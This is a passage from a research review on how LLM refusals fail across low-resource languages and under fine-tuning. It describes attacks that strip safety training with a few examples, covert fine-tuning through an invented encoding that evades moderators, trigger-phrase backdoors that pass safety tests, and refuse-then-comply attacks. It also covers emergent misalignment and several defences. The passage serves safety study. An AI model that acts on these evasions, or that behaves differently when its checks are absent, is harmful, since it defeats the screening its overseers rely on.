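Aziz and colleagues recalibrate the model's existing harmfulness signal without changing its weights. They train a detector on the high-resource languages and use 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language to help set its threshold. The system adds the harmfulness direction if the detector classifies a request as harmful and removes the direction otherwise. Across the six low-resource languages and three models, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. The method increased generation time by at most about 2%.

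The method worked on Llama only with the few target-language examples. The gap between the model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 26.6 points to 41.5 with them, but shrank to 19.0 without them. The method also requires access to the model's activations, and the researchers did not test it against attackers who try to evade it.

A company can instead check requests with a separate filter. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a jailbreak detector and used back-translation to extend its training data to 11 languages. A simpler option is to translate the request into English and run an English filter on it. Lemofouet and colleagues review work on detecting toxic text in which this approach beat multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. However, it depends on the quality of the translation, which tends to be worst for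 the rarest languages.

### How translation and judging affect the results

Most of these studies use machine translation for the request, the reply or both. A bad translation can make a harmful request harmless or meaningless, and a judge may then count the model's answer as compliance. Researchers often check for this by translating the request back into English, but a good match doesn't show that a native speaker would find the wording natural. Ivanova checked her translations by hand, but she relied on her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to do so, and was least confident about Bashkir. For plain requests to GPT-3.5, at least, the translation method made little difference. Deng and colleagues found an average unsafe rate of 11.2% with machine translation and 10.2% with human translation.

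The choice of judge can make a larger difference. Wang et al. and Aziz et al. tested the same three models on Yoruba requests from the same source. Wang et al. translated the replies into English and gave them to WildGuard, an open safety classifier. Aziz et al. used GPT-4o mini, partly because it covers many languages.

| Harmful Yoruba requests refused (%) | WildGuard | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
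| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.0 | 43.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1 | 20.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.4 | 66.6 |

Other details of the tests may explain part of the difference, but GPT-4o mini seems to count too many refusals. Aziz and colleagues had human annotators check 600 replies in low-resource languages. The annotators labelled 127 as refusals, while GPT-4o mini had labelled 146. The true refusal rate in those languages may therefore be even lower than the reported 43.9%.

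A perfect translation of an English benchmark would still miss harms specific to a place or culture. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in Hausa, a West African language, in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b presented toxic local products as safe for people. Newer benchmarks such as UbuntuGuard, for African languages, and IndoSafety, for Indonesian and related languages, include local risks. The three models that Aziz and colleagues studied refused only 6% to 16% of harmful requests from IndoSafety. In most languages, they refused a far larger share of requests translated from English. But some IndoSafety requests concern misleading information or excessive reliance on chatbots, and models may be less likely to refuse such requests in any language.

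## Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples

An attacker who can fine-tune a model can remove its refusals and then make requests in plain English, without having to translate or encode each one. Soon after OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that ten training examples were enough to remove its refusals.

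The study covered attackers who had downloaded a model's weights and those who could only upload examples to a company's fine-tuning service. In the second case, OpenAI ran the training, and customers could set only the number of epochs, or passes through the data.

Each training example i consists of a system prompt sᵢ, a user's message uᵢ and a desired reply aᵢ. Fine-tuning starts from the aligned model's weights θ and looks for the change Δθ that minimizes

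Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where p is the probability that the changed model gives to the desired reply. This is the standard objective, and an honest customer uses the same one. It closely resembles the loss that Zou and colleagues used to find adversarial suffixes, but they kept the weights fixed and searched for text, while fine-tuning keeps the text fixed and changes the weights. No term in the sum rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests, so the earlier safety training has no protection unless somebody adds it.

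### Ten examples against two models

To measure the damage, Qi and colleagues wrote HEx-PHI, a set of 330 requests, with 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), and the "harmfulness rate" is the share of replies that scored 5.

In the first attack, the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmful requests with harmful answers, taken from red-teaming conversations that Anthropic had published. None of these examples appeared in the test. The system prompt instructed the model to always carry out the user's instructions, but the researchers used the same prompt when they tested the original model, so the prompt alone can't explain the change.

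| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo: average score | GPT-3.5 Turbo: harmfulness rate | Llama 2 7B Chat: average score | Llama 2 7B Chat: harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 | 1.8% | 1.06 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 4.75 | 88.8% | 3.58 | 50.0% |
| 50 | 4.71 | 87.0% | 4.52 | 80.3% |
| 100 | 4.82 | 91.8% | 4.54 | 80.0% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. Training Llama 2 on ten examples took five weight updates, because all ten fit into one batch and the researchers made five passes over them.

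A company can try to block this attack by screening the training data, so the researchers also wrote ten examples with no toxic content. In some, the model described itself as a new assistant whose first priority was obedience. In the rest, it carried out harmless requests after a fixed phrase of agreement. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. After ten epochs of training on these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 87.3%. Llama 2's rose from 0% to 72.1% after five epochs and was 68.2% after ten.

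This attack combines fine-tuning with a role-play prompt. The test requests used the same system prompt and form of address as the training examples. Before fine-tuning, that prompt failed on every request and often triggered a refusal. Fine-tuning made the jailbreak prompt work, but the results don't show how the fine-tuned model would behave without the prompt.

Qi and colleagues also found that ordinary harmless training data weakened refusals, though much less.

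### Why so little training is enough

Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make these models safe. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes relatively superficial changes, and their later work on shallow alignment supports this.

The training objective helps explain why the first words of a reply change so quickly. Suppose the aligned model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001, and a later token a probability of 0.9. The first token adds −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, to the loss, and the later one adds only about 0.1. Training therefore acts most strongly on the tokens that determine whether the model refuses or answers. A large number of earlier safety examples does little to prevent this. Once a model refuses reliably, another refusal example barely changes its weights, so the thousandth example need not make refusals much harder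 to undo than the hundredth did.

The attacker also doesn't have to teach the model anything about hacking or fraud, because the model can already produce most of what the attacker wants. In *No, of Course I Can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 91% of harmful requests, but gave a harmful answer 87% of the time when forced to begin without refusing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who describe fine-tuning as putting a model's abilities in a "wrapper" that further fine-tuning can quickly remove.

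This would also explain why fine-tuning on ten examples leads the model to comply with harmful requests in all 11 categories. The model complies in every example, and a general tendency to comply is probably easier to learn than ten separate exceptions.

However, heavier training changes more than the first words of an answer. Kazdan and colleagues trained Llama 3 on up to 5,000 openly harmful examples, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 4% to 78% even when they forced it to begin with a refusal. A defence that protects only the first words would not have stopped this.

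### The contest over fine-tuning services

In 2023, OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data was weak. Qi and colleagues ran their 100 openly harmful examples through the company's public moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. The screening built into the fine-tuning service let all of them through. The researchers' GPT-4 judge gave every example the highest harmfulness score, so better screening was already possible.

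The services soon got better at catching openly harmful data. Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, submitted such a dataset to OpenAI, which flagged 99% of it and rejected the job. They then got around the screening by using harmless text to teach GPT-4 an encoding it had never seen, and training it on harmful examples written in that encoding. A moderator looking at any one example would see either harmless English or apparent nonsense.

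The resulting model gave harmful answers to 99.4% of encoded requests, compared with 0.6% for the original GPT-4 on plain requests. The researchers had included refusals in the training data, so the model still refused every harmful request in plain English, and an ordinary safety test after training would have found nothing wrong. Output filters also did badly. The original GPT-4, acting as a judge, flagged only 4.2% of the encoded answers as harmful.

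Wei and colleagues had described this parity problem a year earlier, but here the attacker creates the gap between the model and its filter. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't learn the encoding well enough to be useful, so the attack again worked on a more capable model and failed on a weaker one. As a defence, Halawi and colleagues tried using the fine-tuned model as its own judge, and it flagged 99.2% of its own encoded answers. But the attacker also controls what the model learns, and could train it to refuse or falsify such checks.

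A fine-tuned model can pass a safety test if its harmful behaviour depends on a trigger that the test doesn't include. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they ended in three particular words. The model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% without those words and 63.3% with them.

Other attackers use only harmless examples, as in the obedience attack. Kazdan and colleagues found that two such attacks worked by removing refusals from the start of the reply. When they had the original aligned model write the first 15 tokens and let the fine-tuned model continue, the attacks' success fell by an average of 71%. It fell by 81% in an idealized version, in which the researchers themselves put a refusal at the start of every reply to a harmful request.

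They then devised an attack that this defence can't stop. The chance of a harmful answer is

p(harm) = p(harm | refusal) · p(refusal) + p(harm | no refusal) · p(no refusal),

where "refusal" means that the reply begins with one. Earlier attacks made refusals rarer. Kazdan and colleagues left them in place and raised p(harm | refusal), by training the model to decline harmless requests and then fulfil them anyway. On Llama 3 8B, the model still began by refusing 86% of the time, but the chance of a harmful answer after a refusal rose from 4% to 65%. Forcing the model to refuse first is useless against this attack, and sometimes made it more effective.

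The attack also worked on commercial services. With 1,000 training examples, it raised the success rate from 9% to 57% on GPT-4o and from 1% to 72% on Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI blocked a dataset of openly harmful examples. Two older attacks that used harmless data did not raise the success rate above that of the unmodified GPT-4o, perhaps because OpenAI moderated fine-tuned models more strictly. OpenAI paid the researchers a bounty for reporting the new attack.

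Limits on how far fine-tuning can change the first tokens of a response have a similar weakness. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) used ten harmless questions to achieve a 92.11% success rate on Llama 2 7B with such a limit in place. Its two-stage training eliminated refusals without directly opposing the limit.

In mid-2024, OpenAI let only trusted commercial partners fine-tune GPT-4, but by January 2025, according to Kazdan and colleagues, customers could upload up to 8 gigabytes of training data. A fine-tuning job failed if too much of its data broke OpenAI's policies, and customers who repeatedly acted suspiciously could lose access. Halawi and colleagues suggest limiting fine-tuning to trusted partners when a model is far more capable than open models. This limit would achieve little for less capable models, because an attacker could fine-tune an open model instead.

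### Defences during and before fine-tuning

The simplest defence is to add examples of refusals to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 refusals to their 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding ten refusals to the ten obedience examples cut the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%. Both reduced rates were still well above the original model's.

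A newer approach is to find the harmful parts of a training example and avoid learning from them. An, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed why this might be necessary in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*. Two safety filters blocked far fewer examples when a harmful question and answer were placed among ordinary mathematics problems in a single training example than when the harmful text stood alone. A strict limit on only the first few tokens is also poorly suited to these mixed examples, because the harmful text can start anywhere in the reply.

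Their defence compares two reference models, one aligned and one that they had deliberately trained to be harmful. Suppose the aligned model gives the next token in a training example a probability of a, and the harmful model gives it b. At the settings they recommend, the defence multiplies the token's pull on the weights by approximately

w = min(1, 2a / (a + b)).

If both models give the token the same probability, w is 1 and training proceeds normally. If a is 0.001 and b is 0.1, w is about 0.02 and the model learns almost nothing from that token. The two reference models differ most at the start of a harmful answer, so the method suppresses learning mainly there, wherever in the example that answer begins. An and colleagues report that models trained this way stayed safe and still learned the customer's task.

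A company can also try to make the model more resistant before any customer touches it. One such method, Booster, simulates an attack during safety training. Let g_s be the gradient from the safety examples, g_h the gradient from a batch of harmful examples, and g′_h the harmful gradient after a small trial step towards learning them. The company trains the model with

g = g_s + λ(g_h − g′_h),

where λ sets the strength of the defence. The added term steers the weights towards a region where a harmful update makes little progress. Another method, Vaccine, disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training so that it learns to refuse even when they shift.

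Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined the two and attacked Llama 2 7B with partly harmful data. The combination produced the least harmful text, with a score of 0.315 on OpenAI's moderation tool, while Booster alone kept the most refusals, at five out of ten prompts. With so few prompts and only one run per method, the comparison can't establish which method is better, but it does suggest that even the better defences leave models quite vulnerable to attack. Each step of safety training also takes about four times as much computation with the combined method, though the company does this training only once.

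### Obeying harmful requests and volunteering harm

These attacks all aim to make a model do what a malicious user asks. Fine-tuning can also make a model produce harmful content that the user didn't ask for, which researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained several models on code with security flaws, and the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

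*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaking from emergent misalignment by the kind of question the model is asked. A jailbreak usually aims to get an answer to a harmful request, while a test for emergent misalignment uses a harmless question on an unrelated subject. A model that explains how to commit fraud when asked, but gives sound advice about a dull weekend, is jailbroken. If it suggests something dangerous for the weekend, it may be more broadly misaligned. A test made up only of harmful requests, such as HEx-PHI, would miss this broader misalignment.

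The harmful answer also has to fall outside the subject of the training data. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* gives the example of a model trained on risky financial advice. If it recommends a reckless investment to somebody who asks how to make money quickly, it is only repeating what it learned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the model must show a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability, since a damaged model can also give bad answers. It warns against relying on a single misalignment rate, because two models with the same rate can misbehave in entirely different ways.

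Training on insecure code did not have this effect when Betley and colleagues presented the code as educational. Flawed code alone is therefore not enough, and what the examples imply about the assistant who wrote it seems to matter. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reviews later work that fits this explanation and traces the effect to internal features representing a persona, or kind of character. One of the studies found that a model learns a generally bad persona more easily than a narrow bad habit. This may also explain why ten harmful examples produce general compliance, though a compliant persona is different from a malicious one and needs a different test.

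Other researchers have since reproduced emergent misalignment in reasoning models and with bad medical advice as the training data. In the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, however, fine-tuning on insecure code produced it only in versions specialized for programming.

### Open weights and missing knowledge

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, and screening, safety tests and output filters no longer help. Methods that make a model harder to retrain still apply, but O'Brien and colleagues note that attackers could consistently undo the existing ones within several hundred training steps, and often far fewer.

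The consequences grow as open models improve. The UK AI Security Institute found that recent open models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, in an analysis quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2026). Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

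O'Brien and colleagues tried to make refusals less important by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text about biology that could help someone build a weapon. The filter worked in two stages:

1. A list of keywords picked out documents containing at least two suspicious terms. About 8% of the pretraining documents did.
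2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, read those documents and decided which to remove.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything that matched the keywords. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with questions about related but less sensitive biology. Many of the original questions were easy to guess, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they removed those that other models could answer without seeing the question. On a harder version that hid the answer choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce the models' general knowledge.

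The filtered models then withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, whereas five steps had been enough to remove many of Llama 2's refusals. The main advantage of filtering is that an attacker has to teach the model something new, while removing refusals only restores an ability the model already has. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

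A well-funded attacker could manage ten thousand steps of fine-tuning, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The researchers did not establish how much more fine-tuning an attack would need to succeed. The attacker would also need a large collection of relevant text.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the questions. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. This may matter less in practice, because someone who can already find the right document may not need much help from the model. Filtering also offers little protection against harms that require no rare knowledge, such as writing a threatening letter.

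Hacking is a harder case than biology because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the effect on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

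| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The released model's success rate was therefore 9.5 points lower than it would have been without the cuts, but more than twice its predecessor's. In this demanding test, the model gets a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

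Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. The company therefore did not repeat the original pretraining, which is an important difference from O'Brien's approach. According to Maier, it removed security data from a later stage of general training and security tasks from reinforcement learning, but kept ordinary programming tasks in both. The new model retained whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about security, and general programming practice probably improved its hacking too.

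Moonshot AI's stated aim was only to avoid pushing the most advanced hacking abilities further through an open release. The company argues that open models also help defenders, for example in checking old code that nobody else reviews. The scores don't show how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the lost 9.5 points. At launch, Moonshot promised to release the full weights by November 4, and anyone who has them can try such fine-tuning without the company's knowledge.

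## Fine-tuning on harmless data: is safety forgotten?

People can also weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Benign fine-tuning is further training on harmless data for an ordinary purpose, such as turning a general chatbot into a tutor for high school students. Qi and colleagues tested it alongside their malicious attacks, using three public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct is used to train models to answer questions about images. The researchers trained for one pass over each dataset, using the officially recommended settings for Llama 2. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a reply with the worst harmfulness score, before and after training.

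| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Not tested | 0.0 → 18.8 |
| For comparison: 100 harmful examples, five passes | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety much less than fine-tuning on harmful data, although Alpaca alone has about 52,000 examples. Refusals of requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning weakened more consistently than refusals of other requests, perhaps because the original safety training covered those subjects less well.

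### What forgetting would predict

Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of previously learned behaviour when a neural network is trained on something new. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) credits earlier researchers, including McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, with describing the problem. It explains that when a network that has learned task A is trained on task B, weights that were important for A change, and the network abruptly loses A. The paper's remedy, elastic weight consolidation, makes those weights harder to change.

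For a language model, A is refusing harmful requests and B is whatever the customer wants. In its simplest form, the forgetting account makes three predictions:

- Refusals weaken further as training continues.
- Replaying old safety examples during the new training restores them.
- The kind of new data matters little.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) adopts this explanation and reports that methods designed to prevent forgetting also reduce the loss of safety, whether or not the customer's data contain harmful examples.

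There are several rival explanations. Qi and colleagues also proposed that helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness. Nearly every example in a dataset like Alpaca shows a model doing what the user asked, so training on it may make the model more willing to comply with any request. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, suspected that a minority of harmless examples causes most of the loss of safety because these examples change the model in much the same way as harmful ones. A third possibility is that alignment is shallow. If refusals depend on the first few words of a reply, any data that change how replies begin can weaken them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also lists "elasticity", the idea that a fine-tuned model reverts towards its pretraining because pretraining used so much more data.

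These explanations overlap. A harmless example may resemble a harmful one to the model precisely because its answer starts without an apology.

### How much data, and what kind

Longer training does not reliably increase the damage to safety. Qi and colleagues found that extra passes over Alpaca did not necessarily raise the harmfulness rate, probably because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% with 100 random examples, and to 71.2% with 5,000.

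Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on three harmless tasks in a row, in all six possible orders: writing code, summarizing German texts and answering science questions. Every sequence left the models less safe than they started, with average attack success rising from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral 7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama 3 8B. But the rate sometimes fell between tasks. In one sequence, Mistral reached 72.9% after two tasks and dropped to 57.9% after the third, which was code. Order also mattered, since training on science questions first raised Llama's rate only to 10.4%, whereas the sequences that ended with science questions left it at 47.7% on average. Forgetting can explain why safety declined overall, but a simple account of forgetting does not predict these reversals.

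The prediction that the kind of data matters little fits the evidence less well. He et al. searched Alpaca for the 100 examples whose internal representations in Llama 2 7B Chat were most similar to those of a few harmful examples. They compared the effect of training on these 100 examples with that of training on several other sets.

| Training data | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 13.0 |
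| 100 random examples that ask for lists | 39.4 |
| 100 random mathematics examples | 56.3 |
| 100 examples most similar to harmful ones | 71.0 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 65.8 |
| All of Alpaca, one pass | 34.6 |

One hundred well-chosen harmless examples therefore damaged safety more than the whole dataset they came from, and about as much as openly harmful data. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect in audio models. Training on harmless recordings selected for similarity raised the jailbreak rate from below 10% to as much as 87%.

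Similarity to harmful data is only part of the explanation. He and colleagues also ranked examples by their gradients, the directions in which they push the model's weights. When the ranking considered only similarity to harmful examples, the 100 least similar examples did at least as much damage as the 100 most similar (53.1% and 46.6%). The ranking separated more damaging examples from less damaging ones only when it also favoured gradients unlike those of refusals. With that change, the figures were 66.5% for the top 100 and 3.8% for the bottom 100. An example's risk may therefore depend less on whether it resembles harmful text than on whether it pushes the model away from refusing.

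The researchers' best evidence is that rewriting the answers to the 100 random examples as lists, with the questions unchanged, raised attack success from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that list answers teach a model to open with a number instead of an apology. They also found that gradients were most informative when calculated on only the first ten tokens of the answer. Both results support the explanation based on first words and are hard to explain as general forgetting.

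Guo and colleagues dispute that special examples are needed to damage safety. They ranked Alpaca examples by gradient in a similar way and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 that should have done the least harm. Attack success still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples and 66.7% for examples chosen by a different ranking method. The choice of examples affected how much damage this model suffered, but none of the choices was safe. The two studies used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes, but different models, requests and judges. It is therefore unclear why the supposedly safest examples were nearly harmless in the other study but not in this one.

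The training method explains another apparent conflict. Guo and colleagues repeated their test with LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Attack success was 2.4% after training on 100 random examples, but rose to 44.8% with 5,000. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B on 100 ordinary examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, and the model's average harmfulness score stayed at about 1 on a scale from 1 to 5.

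Full fine-tuning in Guo's experiment also damaged other abilities. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Guo and colleagues see the decline at 5,000 examples as a sign of catastrophic forgetting, but they argue that the sudden loss of refusals after 100 examples has a different cause, because refusals declined much more than general abilities.

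### Learning to answer what the model used to refuse

Wang and colleagues studied what happens when fine-tuning teaches a model to answer harmless requests that it used to refuse because they sounded dangerous. Like harmful fine-tuning, this training replaces refusals with answers, although the requests and answers are harmless. If the model generalizes the change, it may start answering harmful requests too. They call this safety offset learning.

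They found that safety training was forgotten only when both of two conditions held. First, the model has to refuse many of the training requests initially, so that training must change it substantially. Second, the requests must lack any surface cue that would let the model learn a narrow exception. If a predictable feature marks every request that the model wrongly refuses, the model can learn to disregard that feature and otherwise refuse as before.

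The clearest evidence comes from fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of harmless examples with the same target answers. Before training, the model refused 91% of the requests in one set and 94% in the other. Its attack success rate on 520 harmful requests was 69% after training on the set without a usable cue, and 5% after training on the set with one.

Across nine sets, the initial refusal rate by itself barely predicted the later attack success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.10. In the three sets without a usable cue, the two rose together. Initial refusal rates of 33%, 43% and 91% were followed by attack success rates of 11%, 32% and 69%. Wang and colleagues trained only one model per set, with one random seed, so they rely on the large differences rather than the order of the sets. The measure was also lenient, because it counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success.

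A second experiment used an AI judge to score the harmfulness of the replies. The researchers prepared four versions of the same 100 harmless examples. The answers were identical, but the requests were worded so that the model initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% or 88% of them. After training, the average harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. This experiment also used one seed. Even the larger dataset that Wang and colleagues built for their main test raised the score only to 2.82, compared with 4.64 for openly harmful data.

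Simple forgetting does not easily explain these results, because the datasets differed in how strongly they trained the model against its own refusals, not in how much new material it had to learn. The results fit better with the idea that helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness, and they make that idea more precise. Training a model to answer questions does little to weaken its refusals if it would have answered them anyway, but weakens them a lot if it would have refused, unless the model can treat those questions as a special case.

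This mechanism cannot explain He's results, because when Wang and colleagues checked 100 of the Alpaca examples that He's method selects, they found that Llama 3.1 8B had refused only 2% of them before training. Those examples must weaken refusals in some other way, perhaps through the form of their answers, so more than one explanation is probably correct. They also did less damage in Wang's tests, raising the harmfulness score to 1.59.

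### Learning a new language

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *Tongue-Tied*, tested whether harmless training in an unfamiliar language weakens refusals. They translated Alpaca into Newari, a language of Nepal with very little text online, and also made artificial languages that no model could have seen. They fine-tuned copies of a small Llama 3 model on these data with LoRA and sent each copy 100 harmful requests in both English and its new language.

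| Training data | Unsafe replies in English | Unsafe replies in the new language |
|---|---|---|
| Newari | 32 | 44 |
| Newari, plus translation examples | 44 | 49 |
| Artificial language based on Newari | 28 | 65 |
| The same, plus translation examples | 42 | 67 |

The comparison lacks a figure for the model before training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, using a different judge, found that the original Llama 3 8B answered only 3% of harmful requests from the same benchmark, so the training probably caused most of the unsafe replies in English. It is less clear whether the new language caused them. He et al. reported a rate of 25.9% for Llama 3 8B after training it on 100 random Alpaca examples in English, so training on the full dataset in English might have done as much damage as training on the translation.

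Forgetting probably does not explain the unsafe replies in the new languages. The researchers' preliminary tests suggested that the model did not know these languages before fine-tuning, so it had no safety behaviour in them to forget. Fine-tuning gave it a new ability that its earlier safety training did not fully cover, which is the mismatched generalization that makes low-resource languages risky. Upadhayay and Behzadan saw the same gap after using 4,000 harmless examples to teach an artificial language to an OpenAI model, which they call both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The model gave unsafe replies to 7% of requests in English and 31% in the new language.

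Adding examples of translation between English and the new language significantly increased unsafe replies in English but not in the new language. This suggests that a closer link between the languages helped the loss of safety spread to English, though the translation examples also changed the content of the training data.

When the training data are harmful, the damage spreads between languages. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2 7B on 100 harmful examples in English. The rate of harmful replies rose from 0% to 50.8% in English, from 0% to 48.6% in Chinese and from 3.4% to 42.5% in Arabic. For each of several languages, the researchers then identified the 20% of weights whose changes mattered most for safety. About 46% of the weights in each set were common to all the sets. When the researchers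 copied only these shared weights into the original model, it gave harmful replies to 31.7% of requests in English and 20.0% in Chinese, so refusals in different languages seem to depend partly on the same weights.

When Poppi and colleagues tried to protect refusals by freezing those weights during fine-tuning, the attack changed other weights instead. Copying the newly important weights into the original model did about as much damage in English (30.5%) as copying the first set.

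They also found a counterexample to the idea that learning a language weakens refusals. Outside developers had fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Turkish instructions, and their model gave harmful replies to only 0.9% of requests in English and 2.9% in Turkish. This is only one model, and Llama 3.1 may already have been fairly good at Turkish, but it shows that harmless training in another language need not weaken refusals much.

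### Erased or suppressed

If fine-tuning erases safety training, the developer has to reteach refusals from scratch, but if it only suppresses refusals, a small correction should bring them back.

The forgetting account predicts that replaying safety examples will restore refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this by mixing 500 safety examples into the data for each task. Of these, 350 paired harmful requests with refusals and 150 paired harmless requests, worded to look like attacks, with helpful answers. The training minimized

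task loss + β × (loss on the supplied replies) + α × (difference from the original model's outputs),

where β and α switch the two kinds of replay on or off. With β on, the model learns to give the supplied replies. With α on, it learns to predict the same next tokens as the original model did on those examples. The table shows average percentages over three task orders.

| Training | Mistral 7B: harmful requests answered | Mistral 7B: harmless requests refused | Llama 3 8B: harmful requests answered | Llama 3 8B: harmless requests refused |
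|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 2.8 | 38.3 | 3.5 |
| Tasks + supplied replies | 1.0 | 28.0 | 1.2 | 24.9 |
| Tasks + original outputs | 46.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Tasks + both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 10.5 |

Replaying the supplied replies made Mistral far safer than it had originally been, so the examples must have taught it new refusals, not just restored forgotten ones. Training the models to match their original outputs brought both back to near their original safety levels, as we would expect if fine-tuning had caused forgetting. But this method penalizes any departure from the original model's behaviour, so it should help even if the damage had another cause.

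Guo and colleagues present several pieces of evidence that safety training is suppressed rather than forgotten. After they broke a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. This suggests that much of the earlier training survived, although the results would be easier to interpret if we knew how many examples a model with no safety training needs.

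Guo and colleagues also made the damaged models begin their replies with an apology. In two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had received extra safety training before the harmless examples, this cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% and from 59.6% to 2.1%. They argue that the apology adds no knowledge about safety, so the knowledge must still be there. This argument is weak because, in the shallow alignment experiments, forcing a similar opening made even base models that had never had safety training refuse most harmful requests.

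The model's internal activations give better evidence. Guo and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into predictions of the next word. In the damaged model, refusal words still gained strength through the middle and late layers, but words that begin an answer gained more and overtook them. Copying in the final layer's activations from the undamaged model restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. However, the final layer's activations almost directly determine the next word, so this result is less informative than it sounds.

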